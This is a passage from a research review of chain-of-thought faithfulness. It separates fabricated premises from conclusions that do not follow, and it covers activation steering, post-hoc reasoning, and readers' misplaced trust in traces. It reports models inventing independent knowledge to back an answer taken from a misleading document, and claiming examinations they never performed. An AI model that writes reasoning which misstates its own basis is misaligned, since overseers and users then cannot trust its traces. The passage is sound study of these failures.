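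Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, checked a sample of the traces step by step, without predefined error categories, and flagged more than 30,000 steps. The researchers grouped its criticisms by similarity and merged the groups into eight types of error. At least 98% of the errors on the exam questions were failures of reasoning, while at least 97% of those on the Wikipedia questions involved mishandled evidence.

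The split is probably this extreme partly because of how the categories are defined. In "wrong argument reading", a step misidentifies what the passage claims, for instance by mistaking its conclusion for a premise. This type is counted as a reasoning failure, but in the four-cell table it is a false premise about the passage. It accounted for 34.4% of the errors on exam questions in a smaller set of traces that people labelled. On the Wikipedia questions, the largest type, with 46.2% of the errors, includes both inferences that go beyond the evidence and outright inventions.

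The later labels can't be used to test the split either, because the language models that labelled the full collection chose from different lists of errors for the exam and Wikipedia questions. The finding that the task matters is still believable, since a model that has to find and combine facts from several passages has more chances to get one wrong.

*HyperLogic* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on Chinese-language logic puzzles that also supply all the facts. For each model, 50% to 64% of errors involved missing a case that the rules allow or including one that they forbid. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol missed valid cases at least 2.4 times as often as it added invalid ones. The paper concludes that current models are much worse at keeping track of every possibility than at reading the rules.

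Like the reversed orderings in the golfers and cars traces, a missed case can be either failure, depending on what the model writes. If a puzzle allows four seating orders and the model writes that there are only three, it has stated a false premise. If it lists three and then draws a conclusion about every order, the list is true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests the other extreme, questions that nobody could answer from the evidence. The researchers showed simulated videos to models that process both images and text. In some videos a wall hid the crucial event, and others stopped before the outcome was clear. The right response was to say that the outcome couldn't be determined. For each of six models, the researchers sampled about 100 replies that gave a definite answer instead.

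Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each reply asserted an observation that the video didn't support, and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of replies contained a fabricated observation, 74% to 89% contained an invalid inference, and 73% to 85% contained both. Mixed failure was therefore the most common result. Pure non-entailment could account for at most 13% of any model's failures, because at least 87% of each model's replies contained a fabricated observation. Pramono and colleagues call all of these replies confabulations, whether or not the conclusion follows.

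In one video, a wall completely hid an object's movement. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the object entered from the right at one second, hit the wall on the left at 3.2 seconds and bounced back, so it reached the wall. The model fabricated the whole trajectory, but its answer follows from it.

The fabrication rate is so high partly because the researchers chose replies that give a definite answer about an event the model can't see. A model can offer little support for such an answer without inventing it. The rate would presumably be much lower for videos that show the outcome.

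To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 100 of the replies themselves. Across four labels, the judge's labels matched theirs 93.1% of the time, and their own labels matched each other 93.8% of the time. The match was 97% for fabricated observations, but almost every reply had one, so a judge that always reported a fabrication would have scored about as well. The 94.5% match for invalid inferences is more informative because that label varied more.

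Even so, the rate of invalid inference is hard to interpret. Pramono and colleagues describe the typical failure as an invented observation followed by an internally consistent story. If that story leads to the answer, the reply should count as a confabulation, not a mixed failure. Information that the videos could not support the conclusions may have led the judge to treat them as invalid, which is the kind of influence described in the previous section.

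### Misleading documents and reversed questions

A model can also support a wrong answer that someone else suggested. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 factual questions and showed them a document that gave a wrong answer. Some of the responses that adopted the document's answer also claimed independent knowledge of it. For example, when the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, although no such village exists.

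The study reports such invented support in 15.2% of the responses in which Llama 4 Maverick followed the document, and in 3.6% to 6.2% for the other seven models. These figures are upper bounds, because the detector searched for phrases such as "I know" or "from my training" near the wrong answer, and a manual review found that about 40% of the responses it flagged were false alarms. Correcting for this lowers Llama's figure to about 9%.

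The opposite failure, in which a model concludes that the document is wrong but gives the document's answer anyway, seems almost absent. Only one case was confirmed, from a Gemini model. The paper gives the number of responses that followed the document as both 2,763 and 2,263. The counts for the eight models add up to 2,263, so the larger number is probably a mistake. One case is about 0.04% of either total.

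The paper's figures work out to about 150 flagged responses across all the models, of which perhaps 90 were real cases of invented support, compared with one contradiction. Both counts are narrow, however. The detector misses any invention that the model doesn't present as its own knowledge. In about two thirds of the responses, the model had also been told to answer only from the document, so it had little reason to claim knowledge of its own.

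The single contradiction is an even poorer measure of non-entailment, because an answer can lack support without contradicting the reasoning. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to name Tsutomu Seki's occupation, given a document that said he was a politician. In two conditions, the model recalled that Seki was an astronomer who had discovered a comet and also taught guitar. It rejected the document's answer in one condition. In the other, it speculated that there might be a second Tsutomu Seki and accepted "politician", although nothing it had recalled supported that answer.

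Jeripity Venkata found 71 pairs of traces in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The two traces in these pairs had an average similarity score of 0.784, close to the 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and far above the 0.140 for unrelated traces. A consistent set of facts can't entail two opposite answers, so some of these traces probably end in answers that don't follow from their premises, which the study didn't count. However, the similarity measure can miss small changes that reverse the meaning, such as an added "not".

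The answer also depends on whether premises are judged against the world or against the document. If a model writes that Seki is a politician because the document says so, the premise is false but agrees with the document. Almost every response that followed the document could therefore count as either a confabulation or sound reasoning.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions without giving them a misleading document. In each pair, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", one answer must be yes and the other no. They counted the pairs where a model tended to give the same answer to both questions, matching its general preference for "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The share of such pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for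 GPT-4o-mini.

An automatic rater then sorted the inconsistent pairs by how the model had supported its answers. The median model altered only the facts in 52% of these pairs. For instance, a model might give a film one release date in its first answer and a different one in its second. In another 18%, the model changed only its argument. Counting the pairs where it changed both, the model changed its argument in 45% of pairs, which implies that it altered facts in roughly four fifths.

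The clearest kind of non-entailment, which Arcuschin and colleagues call "answer flipping," was less common. In these cases, the model gives identical reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse its answer. The researchers warn that all of these patterns have imprecise boundaries and that raters agreed only moderately on them.

A change of argument can belong in more than one cell. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, because the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, on the grounds that the two places are on different continents and "south" therefore has no practical meaning for them. If the claim about "south" is a premise, it is false and the answer follows from it. If it is a conclusion drawn from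 the locations, the premises are true but the reasoning is bad.

### How the labels change the ratio

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) shows how much such choices can change the totals. It describes a system, built on an 11-billion-parameter model, that generates premises to support each possible answer to a question. The system then asks the model whether it considers the premises true and the inference valid, and picks the answer with the best-scoring argument. The researchers examined 51 of the system's failures on elementary science questions and attributed 33% to false beliefs, 47% to reasoning errors and 20% to faulty questions.

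On these figures, bad reasoning is the more common failure. But the reasoning errors include a large group that the four-cell table would treat differently:

| Type of failure | Share | Example or description | Place in the four-cell table |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Plants in a desert grow closer together, because scarce water forces them to | Confabulation |
| Near-repeat of the answer | 20% | One premise restates the answer in slightly different words | Confabulation |
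| Basic reasoning error | 10% | New leaves begin to grow in autumn, because old leaves fall then and new leaves begin to grow | Non-entailment |
| Backward inference | 9% | Cooking requires a fire, because cooking requires heat and fire can supply heat | Non-entailment |
| Overlooked exception | 8% | Strawberries often have seeds inside, because fruits often do | Non-entailment, on a strict standard |
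| Faulty question | 20% | The question is ambiguous or has more than one right answer | None |

The near-repeats are circular arguments for wrong answers, which count as confabulations. Reclassifying them changes the totals to 53% confabulation and 27% non-entailment, which makes confabulation the more common failure. The example about leaves also has a premise that nearly repeats the conclusion, so another grader might reclassify it too.

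Tafjord and colleagues examined only the failures where the same model had chosen the right answer when asked directly, which were fewer than half of Entailer's failures. This left out cases where a false belief led the model to the wrong answer both times, so the sample probably understates how often false beliefs caused the failure. Entailer's checks would also have removed many premises that the model rated as false, so its arguments aren't typical of ordinary model output.

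More recent studies of mathematical reasoning group errors in ways that hide the distinction. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) studied wrong answers from Qwen3-8B and counted invalid logical steps as "factual errors", along with bad arithmetic and misremembered facts. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) listed incorrect claims about mathematical facts under "logical reasoning". A reader who compared only the main headings could conclude that one set of traces had no logical errors and the other had no factual ones.

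*Reasoning Jury* has separate categories for false mathematical claims and faulty inferences. It also separates final answers that have no connection to the derivation from those that contradict correct earlier work. Answers in either of the last two categories could fail to follow from the earlier work, but only the second category requires that work to be correct.

The ratio also depends on how many labels each trace can receive. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro label only the most critical mistake in each wrong answer that a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave to competition problems. A missing or misused fact was a "conceptual" error and an invalid inference was a "reasoning" error, so a trace with both could count as only one. If Pramono and colleagues had used this rule, at least 73% of each model's failures would have had two eligible labels, and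 the ratio would have depended on which mistake the judge considered more critical.

### When the answer is right

Most of these comparisons concern wrong answers, but bad inferences seem to make up a larger share of the faults in arguments for right answers. Six people assessed 100 of Entailer's arguments for correct answers and judged about 90% of the premises to be correct. They were unsure about nearly all the others and called only one false. But they said the conclusion clearly followed in only a little over 70% of the arguments. For explanations from Macaw, an older question-answering system, the figure was 34%.

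Pham and colleagues found that a model can make either kind of error and still reach the right answer. In their human-labelled set, this happened in about half of the traces with at least one unsupported step. The figure was 47.3% for the exam questions, where most errors were failures of reasoning, and 51.6% for the Wikipedia questions, where most involved evidence. They chose these traces because language-model judges disagreed about them, so the figures may not apply to easier cases.

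In mathematics, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for correct answers that depended on plainly illogical steps. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult university contest, and found such steps in both ordinary and reasoning models. For each of the three developers tested, the reasoning model produced them less often than the ordinary model.

One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that *n* = 1 works, tried a single set of numbers for *n* = 2, and concluded that only *n* = 1 works. The answer is correct, but one failed attempt doesn't rule out other solutions. The model also wrote that it had reached its conclusion after "careful examination of the constraints", but the trace contains no such examination. A grader who counts that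 remark as a premise would also find a fabrication here.

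## What happens when a model is pushed toward a wrong answer?

Counting failures in ordinary output shows which ones accompany wrong answers, but not how the model arrived at those answers. To study this more directly, researchers take a question that a model answers correctly, alter the model's internal activations until it gives the wrong answer, and read the reasoning it writes. This technique, activation steering, produced the traces about golfers, limes and whistleblowing described earlier. Steered models invent premises and draw unsupported conclusions, often in the same trace. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can have an answer before it reasons and then write reasoning to fit it, but other explanations are consistent with much of the same evidence.

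### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues used two models from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks. In Anachronisms, the question is whether a sentence mixes historical periods, as when someone at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone. In Logical Deduction, it is about the order of three objects. In Sports Understanding, it is whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and in Social Chemistry, it is whether an action is appropriate.

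Every prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The model then wrote its reasoning and chose option A or B, one meaning yes and the other no. The researchers randomised the order of the options so that a preference for the letter A wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for "yes".

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. The researchers recorded the activation at the final colon of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

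w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of possible activations. For another 500 questions, they measured how closely each activation pointed in that direction. If the match is closer for questions the model later answers "yes", its answer is partly predictable before it writes any reasoning.

They report the quality of these predictions as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Logical Deduction, the five models' AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. On the other tasks, they were above 0.9, except for one model on the sports questions.

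Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of the Anachronisms questions correctly, yet its AUC was 0.988. A direction that tracked only the correct answer would have mispredicted the model's answer about a third of the time, so the direction must predict what the model will answer, including its mistakes.

Cox and colleagues suggest that AUCs are low on Logical Deduction because models work out these answers while they write. Reasoning did improve accuracy most on this task, but the results for individual models don't fit the explanation well. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning (62.4% correct without it and 62.2% with it) and had the lowest AUC. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, from 65.4% to 89.6%, and had the highest AUC. The weaker models may have been close to guessing, which would have left little to predict.

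A model may still change its answer even when that answer is predictable. To test this, the researchers took 50 correct responses per model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In a second test, they replaced it with the reasoning mentioned earlier that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table shows the range across the five models in how often the answer changed.

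| Task | Lowest AUC of the five models | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On Anachronisms, the models nearly always gave the same answer with or without their reasoning, but they changed it more than half the time when the reasoning text supported a different answer. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override it, which is a weaker claim than saying the answer was already fixed.

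### Steering the answer

A direction that predicts an answer may have no part in producing it. To find out, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activation at every token after the prompt, in the layer where w predicted answers best:

x̃ = x + αw

Here x is the original activation, x̃ is the altered one and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes toward "yes" and a negative α toward "no". Because w is the difference between the average "yes" and "no" activations at the colon, α = 1 moves an activation by the distance between those averages. The researchers used strengths from 2 to 20, so even the weakest push moved activations twice that distance. They steered only on questions the model had answered correctly, and always toward the opposite answer, so every flipped answer was wrong.

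Cox and colleagues report that steering flipped the answer in more than half of cases. Strong steering also produced more responses without a readable answer, and the researchers stopped increasing the strength once none of the responses had one.

Any large enough disturbance might change a model's answer, so as a control the researchers pushed activations equally far in random directions at right angles to w. This also flipped answers, at rates that generally levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task. Steering along w flipped more answers for every model and task. The difference was greatest for the largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

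The control used a different set of questions, including some that the model had originally answered wrongly. This probably doesn't undermine the comparison, because a model is likely to be less sure of its wrong answers. Those answers would be easier to flip, which would overstate the control's effect.

### What the flipped traces contain

In an early version of the experiment, researchers steered Gemma 2 9B on sports questions. Asked whether the basketball player De'Aaron Fox could have scored a bicycle kick, the model wrote that Fox plays basketball and, falsely, that a bicycle kick is a common goal in basketball (a confabulation), so the sentence is plausible. Asked whether Frederik Andersen could have crossed the blue line, it wrote that Andersen is a hockey player and that crossing the blue line is a hockey term, but then called the sentence implausible, which did not follow from those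 premises (a non-entailment).

The two failures were about equally common among the 69 wrong answers in that experiment. In the 200 traces that Cox and colleagues later drew to test their judge, both were less common than mixed failures:

| | Early experiment | Later sample |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 9B | All five |
| Questions | Sports | All four tasks |
| Steering strength | 8 | 2 to 20 |
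| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-5-mini |
| Non-entailment | 34 (49%) | 40 (20%) |
| Confabulation | 31 (45%) | 47 (23.5%) |
| Mixed failure | At most 4 (6%) | 108 (54%) |
| Sound | – | 5 (2.5%) |

Confabulations made up 48% of pure failures in the early experiment and 54% in the later sample, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixed failures changed much more, rising from almost none to more than half.

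Steering strength is probably part of the reason. Cox and colleagues found that mixed failures generally became more common as they steered harder. The six traces they print fit this trend but are far too few to establish it. The two confabulations came from a strength of 2, the non-entailments from 6 and 12, and the mixed failures from 12 and 14. The strength of 8 in the early experiment isn't directly comparable, because the researchers found that experiment's steering direction by a different method and it may have had a different length.

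The choice of questions also matters, since mixed failures were consistently more common on Logical Deduction, which the early count left out. The choice of traces matters too, because the researchers graded up to 50 flipped traces from each combination of model, task and strength, and skipped combinations with fewer than 20. This underrepresents weak steering that flips few answers, which probably produces the clearest reasoning.

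A consistent difference between the judges might explain some of the rest of the gap. GPT-5-mini, unlike GPT-4, didn't have to separate the premises from the conclusion, and it tended to add a second fault when it graded traces again. Its grades varied far too little between the two runs to explain a gap of nearly 50 percentage points. The researchers published the early traces, so anyone could check for a consistent difference by having GPT-5-mini grade them.

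Until then, 54% is best read as specific to this mixture of models, tasks and strengths, since a different mixture could easily have given a very different figure.

### Through the text or around it

Suppose a model has an answer before it starts to reason. That initial answer could shape the reasoning that leads to the final answer, or it could affect the final answer directly, regardless of the reasoning.

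Confabulation suggests that the model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote. The model writes that bicycle kicks belong to basketball, and "plausible" is the right conclusion from that premise. In cases of non-entailment, something other than the written reasoning seems to have produced the answer. The model writes two facts that show Andersen's sentence to be plausible and then calls it implausible, so those facts can't have led it to that conclusion.

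Cox and colleagues argue that steering does not work only by changing what the model writes, because then the text should change to support the new answer. In a non-entailment, the text stays largely correct while the answer changes.

Confabulation is weaker evidence that the model reached its answer through the false premise. Steering continues while the model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so it could influence each of them separately. The false premise would then support the answer without having caused it.

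In the experiment with edited reasoning, the researchers changed only the reasoning text, so the results give some idea of how much the text alone could affect the answer. On Anachronisms, wrong reasoning changed most answers, so a confabulated trace could plausibly have caused the wrong answer. On Social Chemistry, it changed between 10% and 38% of answers, so a confabulated trace there, such as the one about whistleblowing, would often not have changed the answer without a further push.

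Mixed failures, which made up most of the sample, are harder to classify because neither route alone describes them. They contain false statements, so steering has probably affected the text, but those statements don't lead to the answer. In the trace about three birds, for example, the model made an odd comment about what each fact shows and then rejected a true statement.

### Could steering have changed the model's beliefs?

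Steering may change what the model treats as true, as well as its answer. If steering made the model treat Lionel Messi as a basketball player, a trace that started from this mistake would be a confabulation, but it would also be faithful to the model's reasoning. Such a trace would not be evidence that the model had fitted its reasoning to an answer.

The researchers who ran the early experiment thought this explanation unlikely because it works much better in one direction than in the other. To make a sentence seem implausible, the model can deny almost anything, such as that Messi exists or that free kicks are part of any sport. But to make "LeBron James took a penalty kick" seem plausible, it needs premises that fit together. James has to play soccer, or penalty kicks have to be part of basketball, or both have to belong to some third sport.

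Random damage to the model's beliefs would seldom produce premises that match the answer. A bias toward a single sport would, but the steered traces named many different sports. The researchers concluded that the model was probably planning its premises to support the answer.

The argument works against random damage, but a match between the sports given for the athlete and the action may need less planning than it seems to. In all three confabulations printed in the early write-up, the model names the athlete's sport correctly and then assigns the action to that sport. It puts bicycle kicks in basketball, a soccer move named after Maradona in hockey, and getting on base in football. The worked examples in the prompt had already taught the model to write one sentence about the athlete and another about the action. A push toward "plausible" might make it more likely to affirm whatever connection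 it is writing about. In that case, it would repeat the sport it had just named without needing to choose its final answer first.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by steering the model in the same way and asking it a question that involves no verdict about Fox, such as which sport bicycle kicks belong to. If it answered "basketball", steering would have changed what it treats as true. If it answered "soccer", the false premise would more likely depend on the conclusion the model was heading for.

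### Could steering have pushed the answer directly?

Steering may cause non-entailment by changing the final answer directly, which is a simpler explanation than an earlier answer overriding the reasoning. Steering is still active when the model writes its last line, such as "(B) No, the sentence is implausible". A push toward "implausible" at that point could change the answer even if the model had none in mind when it began.

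Cox and colleagues concede part of this, saying that w probably doesn't represent anything like "my answer is A". They think it captures general concepts, such as being implausible or out of date, which determine the answer in the context of a particular question. To check, they converted each direction into the words it makes more likely. The "no" end for Gemma 2 2B on sports included "unlikely", and the "no" ends for the two smaller Qwen models on Social Chemistry included "unacceptable". But many of the other words were unrelated, such as "Hotspur", which was among the top five for the "yes" end of Gemma 2 2B's direction on Logical Deduction.

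If steering adds the concept "implausible" at every token, we should expect the model to state true premises and still conclude "implausible" when the steering is strong enough to change the conclusion but too weak to change the stated facts. When the premises don't entail the conclusion, something other than the written argument determined the answer, but this doesn't show that an unsteered model has a stored answer that works in the same way.

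Researchers could investigate further by stopping the steering just before the answer line. Most non-entailments should then disappear if a direct push on the answer caused them, while confabulations should remain if the false premises led the model to the wrong answer. This test would be imperfect because the model would still have access to the altered activations from earlier tokens. Researchers could also give the finished text to an unsteered copy of the model and see which answer it chose.

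Tests of this kind interfere with the process they are meant to measure. As Kang, Musker and colleagues state in the subtitle of *Schrödinger's CoT*, measuring the causal effect of chains of thought alters that effect.

### Could the model have broken down?

Cox and colleagues give two reasons to think that a loss of reasoning ability doesn't fully explain the model's mistakes, though such a loss may also produce both false premises and bad inferences. First, random pushes of the same size flipped fewer answers. Second, confabulated traces are coherent. The model has to pick a falsehood that makes the wrong answer follow, which they consider a sign of intact reasoning.

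The comparison with random pushes is convincing for the larger models, which mostly withstood them. But the same paper also has good evidence of breakdown, since mixed failures and unreadable answers both became more common with stronger steering. At a strength of 12, one model produced the nonsense word "choyevness". Breakdown probably explains many of the 108 mixed failures but few of the 47 confabulations.

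The control is also incomplete. The researchers compared how often answers flipped under steering along w and under random steering, but had the judge grade only the traces steered along w. Grading the traces that random steering flipped would be a useful comparison. If a similar share of them were confabulations, it would mean that small models produce fluent false premises whenever they are disturbed, and such premises would be weak evidence of the effect of a predetermined answer.

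### Does the same thing happen in reasoning models?

All five models are small and old, and none is a reasoning model, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Its answers were also harder to predict in advance than the other models' answers, except on Anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9.

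A reasoning model may work out its answer mostly in the trace. This would explain the low AUCs, and it might also explain why steering failed on Anachronisms, if the final answer depends more on the written reasoning than on the model's early answer. But steering can also fail for technical reasons. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns that the direction that best predicts whether a model will succeed may not be the best one for steering it.

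GPT-OSS 20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. They successfully steered two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, so it is unlikely that reasoning models in general resist steering.

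The experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues is the closest to a replication, although it concerns a different kind of decision. A model received a request and a list of software tools and decided whether to call one. The researchers subtracted the average activation before "no tool" decisions from the average before "tool" decisions, then added multiples of the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. At full strength, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and whether the push was toward or away from calling a tool. As a stricter control than random directions, they used a direction that separated true from false statements in an unrelated task, with activations of similar size, and it changed no decisions.

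In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. Steered toward a tool call, it still notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, then concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100. This would be a non-entailment in the four-cell table.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered response with the original and chose which of six categories best described the change. The table adds up the results for both steered models and both test sets. It includes only changed decisions on which the two judges agreed.

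| How the steered response differed | Pushed toward calling a tool | Pushed away from calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, settings or user wishes | 108 (67%) | 4 (5%) |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 (30%) | 0 |
| Hedged or reconsidered much more | 0 | 29 (33%) |
| Wavered between the two decisions | 4 (2%) | 32 (36%) |
| Argued fluently for the new decision | 1 (1%) | 23 (26%) |
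| Total | 161 | 88 |

Fabrication was common only when a model was steered toward a tool call. This is probably because a tool call needs details that the user may not have given, such as a volume or a place, while a model can justify not calling the tool by raising a doubt. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one. When the researchers steered it away from the tool, it questioned whether it also needed the state, then asked the user for more information. The early sports experiment suggested a similar asymmetry, since an answer of "plausible" needed matching premises while "implausible" needed only a denial. How often a steered model fabricates may therefore depend heavily on what the wrong answer requires.

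These categories don't exactly match confabulation and non-entailment. The judges had to choose one label even if two applied, and they didn't check whether the decision followed from the invented facts. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered decisions that were already wrong, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

The experiment also suggests that some of steering's effect probably builds up in the text as the model writes. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without reasoning first, and the same steering changed more decisions when it reasoned. At full strength on one test set, steering toward a tool call succeeded 62% of the time with reasoning and 29% without. If steering acted only on the final decision, reasoning should have made little difference. However, a longer response also gives steering more tokens to act on, which could explain some of the gap.

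The evidence about early answers in much larger reasoning models comes from prediction, not steering. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained a probe to predict the final answer by combining activations from many tokens of the reasoning so far. They also used another language model to classify whether the same text had indicated an answer yet.

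On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both began close to chance and improved together as DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The gap between the probe and the reader on these harder questions was larger for GPT-OSS 120B, but still smaller than on the recall questions. A large reasoning model may therefore have an early answer to an easy question and still need its reasoning for a hard one. Standard linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance in this study, so a weak result from a simple probe doesn't prove that a reasoning model has no early answer.

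Other results also make it hard to separate reasoning models from other models. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues) found that, on analytical and commonsense questions, models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output relied heavily on their traces, while ordinary instruction-trained models and reasoning models often used theirs post hoc. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports post-hoc reasoning in three model families. It found that before reasoning begins, the models represent how correct they consider each option, and that this representation appears at the punctuation mark following the option.

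## How should each failure change a reader's trust in a trace?

A reader can find a non-entailment from the trace alone, but usually needs outside knowledge to find a confabulation. In the limes trace, the conclusion contradicts the statement that the premises support. The trace about LeBron James being a soccer player has no such visible error. The same argument would be sound if it were about Lionel Messi, so a reader who has heard of neither man can't tell the good trace from the bad one. If a premise misquotes the question, though, the reader can find the error by comparing the two.

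For a reader who can't check the facts, a coherent trace rules out only the failures that involve a bad inference. How much this helps depends on which failure is more common. Suppose that 30 of 100 traces are faulty, and that a reader discards every trace whose answer doesn't follow. If 25 of the faulty traces are non-entailments and 5 are confabulations, the reader keeps 75 traces, of which 5 (7%) are faulty. If 5 are non-entailments and 25 are confabulations, the reader keeps 95 traces, of which 25 (26%) are faulty, only slightly below the original 30%. Coherence is therefore good evidence that a trace is sound on a logic puzzle that supplies every fact, but weak evidence on a question about obscure facts.

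### Do people notice the faults?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to judge a model's reasoning. Each person saw an image and a short text about a social situation, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its explanation. The researchers started with error-free explanations and edited most of them in one of three ways. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The last column below shows the share of people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more.

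| Edit to the explanation | Reported an error | Missed it and relied on the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Left out a premise or step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Added a contradiction or an unsupported conclusion | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented a detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

Participants noticed invented details almost as often as contradictions, but they could check because they had the image and the text in front of them. Someone reading a trace about a distant river or an unfamiliar athlete has nothing similar to check against.

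The result for omissions shows that readers can miss a fault even when they need only the trace to find it. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences in the trace, but has to notice that a sentence is missing to find an omission. Park and colleagues add that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case "no error" was a reasonable answer. A non-entailment is therefore easy to spot when the premises support the opposite answer, as with the limes, and harder to spot when they just don't establish the answer given.

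People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, about the same as people who saw a faultless explanation (3.23), while people who reported an error rated it at 1.99. The most people relied on a faulty explanation when the error was an omission, mainly because more people missed omissions. Among people who missed an error, the calculated share who went on to rely on the model was between 39% and 47% for every type of edit.

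Confident wording also made people less critical. They reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with words such as "might" and in 40.5% of those with phrases such as "without doubt", although their average trust hardly changed.

All of these detection rates may be higher than they would be in everyday reading, because the researchers asked directly about errors, which prompts people to look for them. Participants also didn't have to say where the error was, so some correct reports were probably lucky guesses.

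Language models also had the most trouble with omissions. Park and colleagues gave the task to six models that process images and text. The models detected 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A prompt specifically about omissions detected 90% of them, but also falsely flagged half of the faultless explanations.

### Do traces create misplaced confidence?

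Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who could not easily check a model's answers. They showed high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 participants each saw different material alongside the answer.

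| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

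Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but people who saw the trace accepted more right answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The researchers favour showing arguments on both sides, which gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so most of the differences in the table could easily be chance.

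Participants were more likely to accept an answer, but less likely to judge it correctly, when they found the trace helpful for understanding how the model had reached it. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful.

Readers judge answers much better when they can verify them themselves. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to display reasoning, people who read raw traces judged 17 of 18 answers correctly on easy questions with clear answers. The sample is tiny, and the easy questions probably explain the result more than the traces do.

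*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. We would expect both effects from the difference between fabricated premises and unsupported conclusions, because a source gives readers a way to check a premise, while an inconsistency lets them see that something is wrong without checking any facts.

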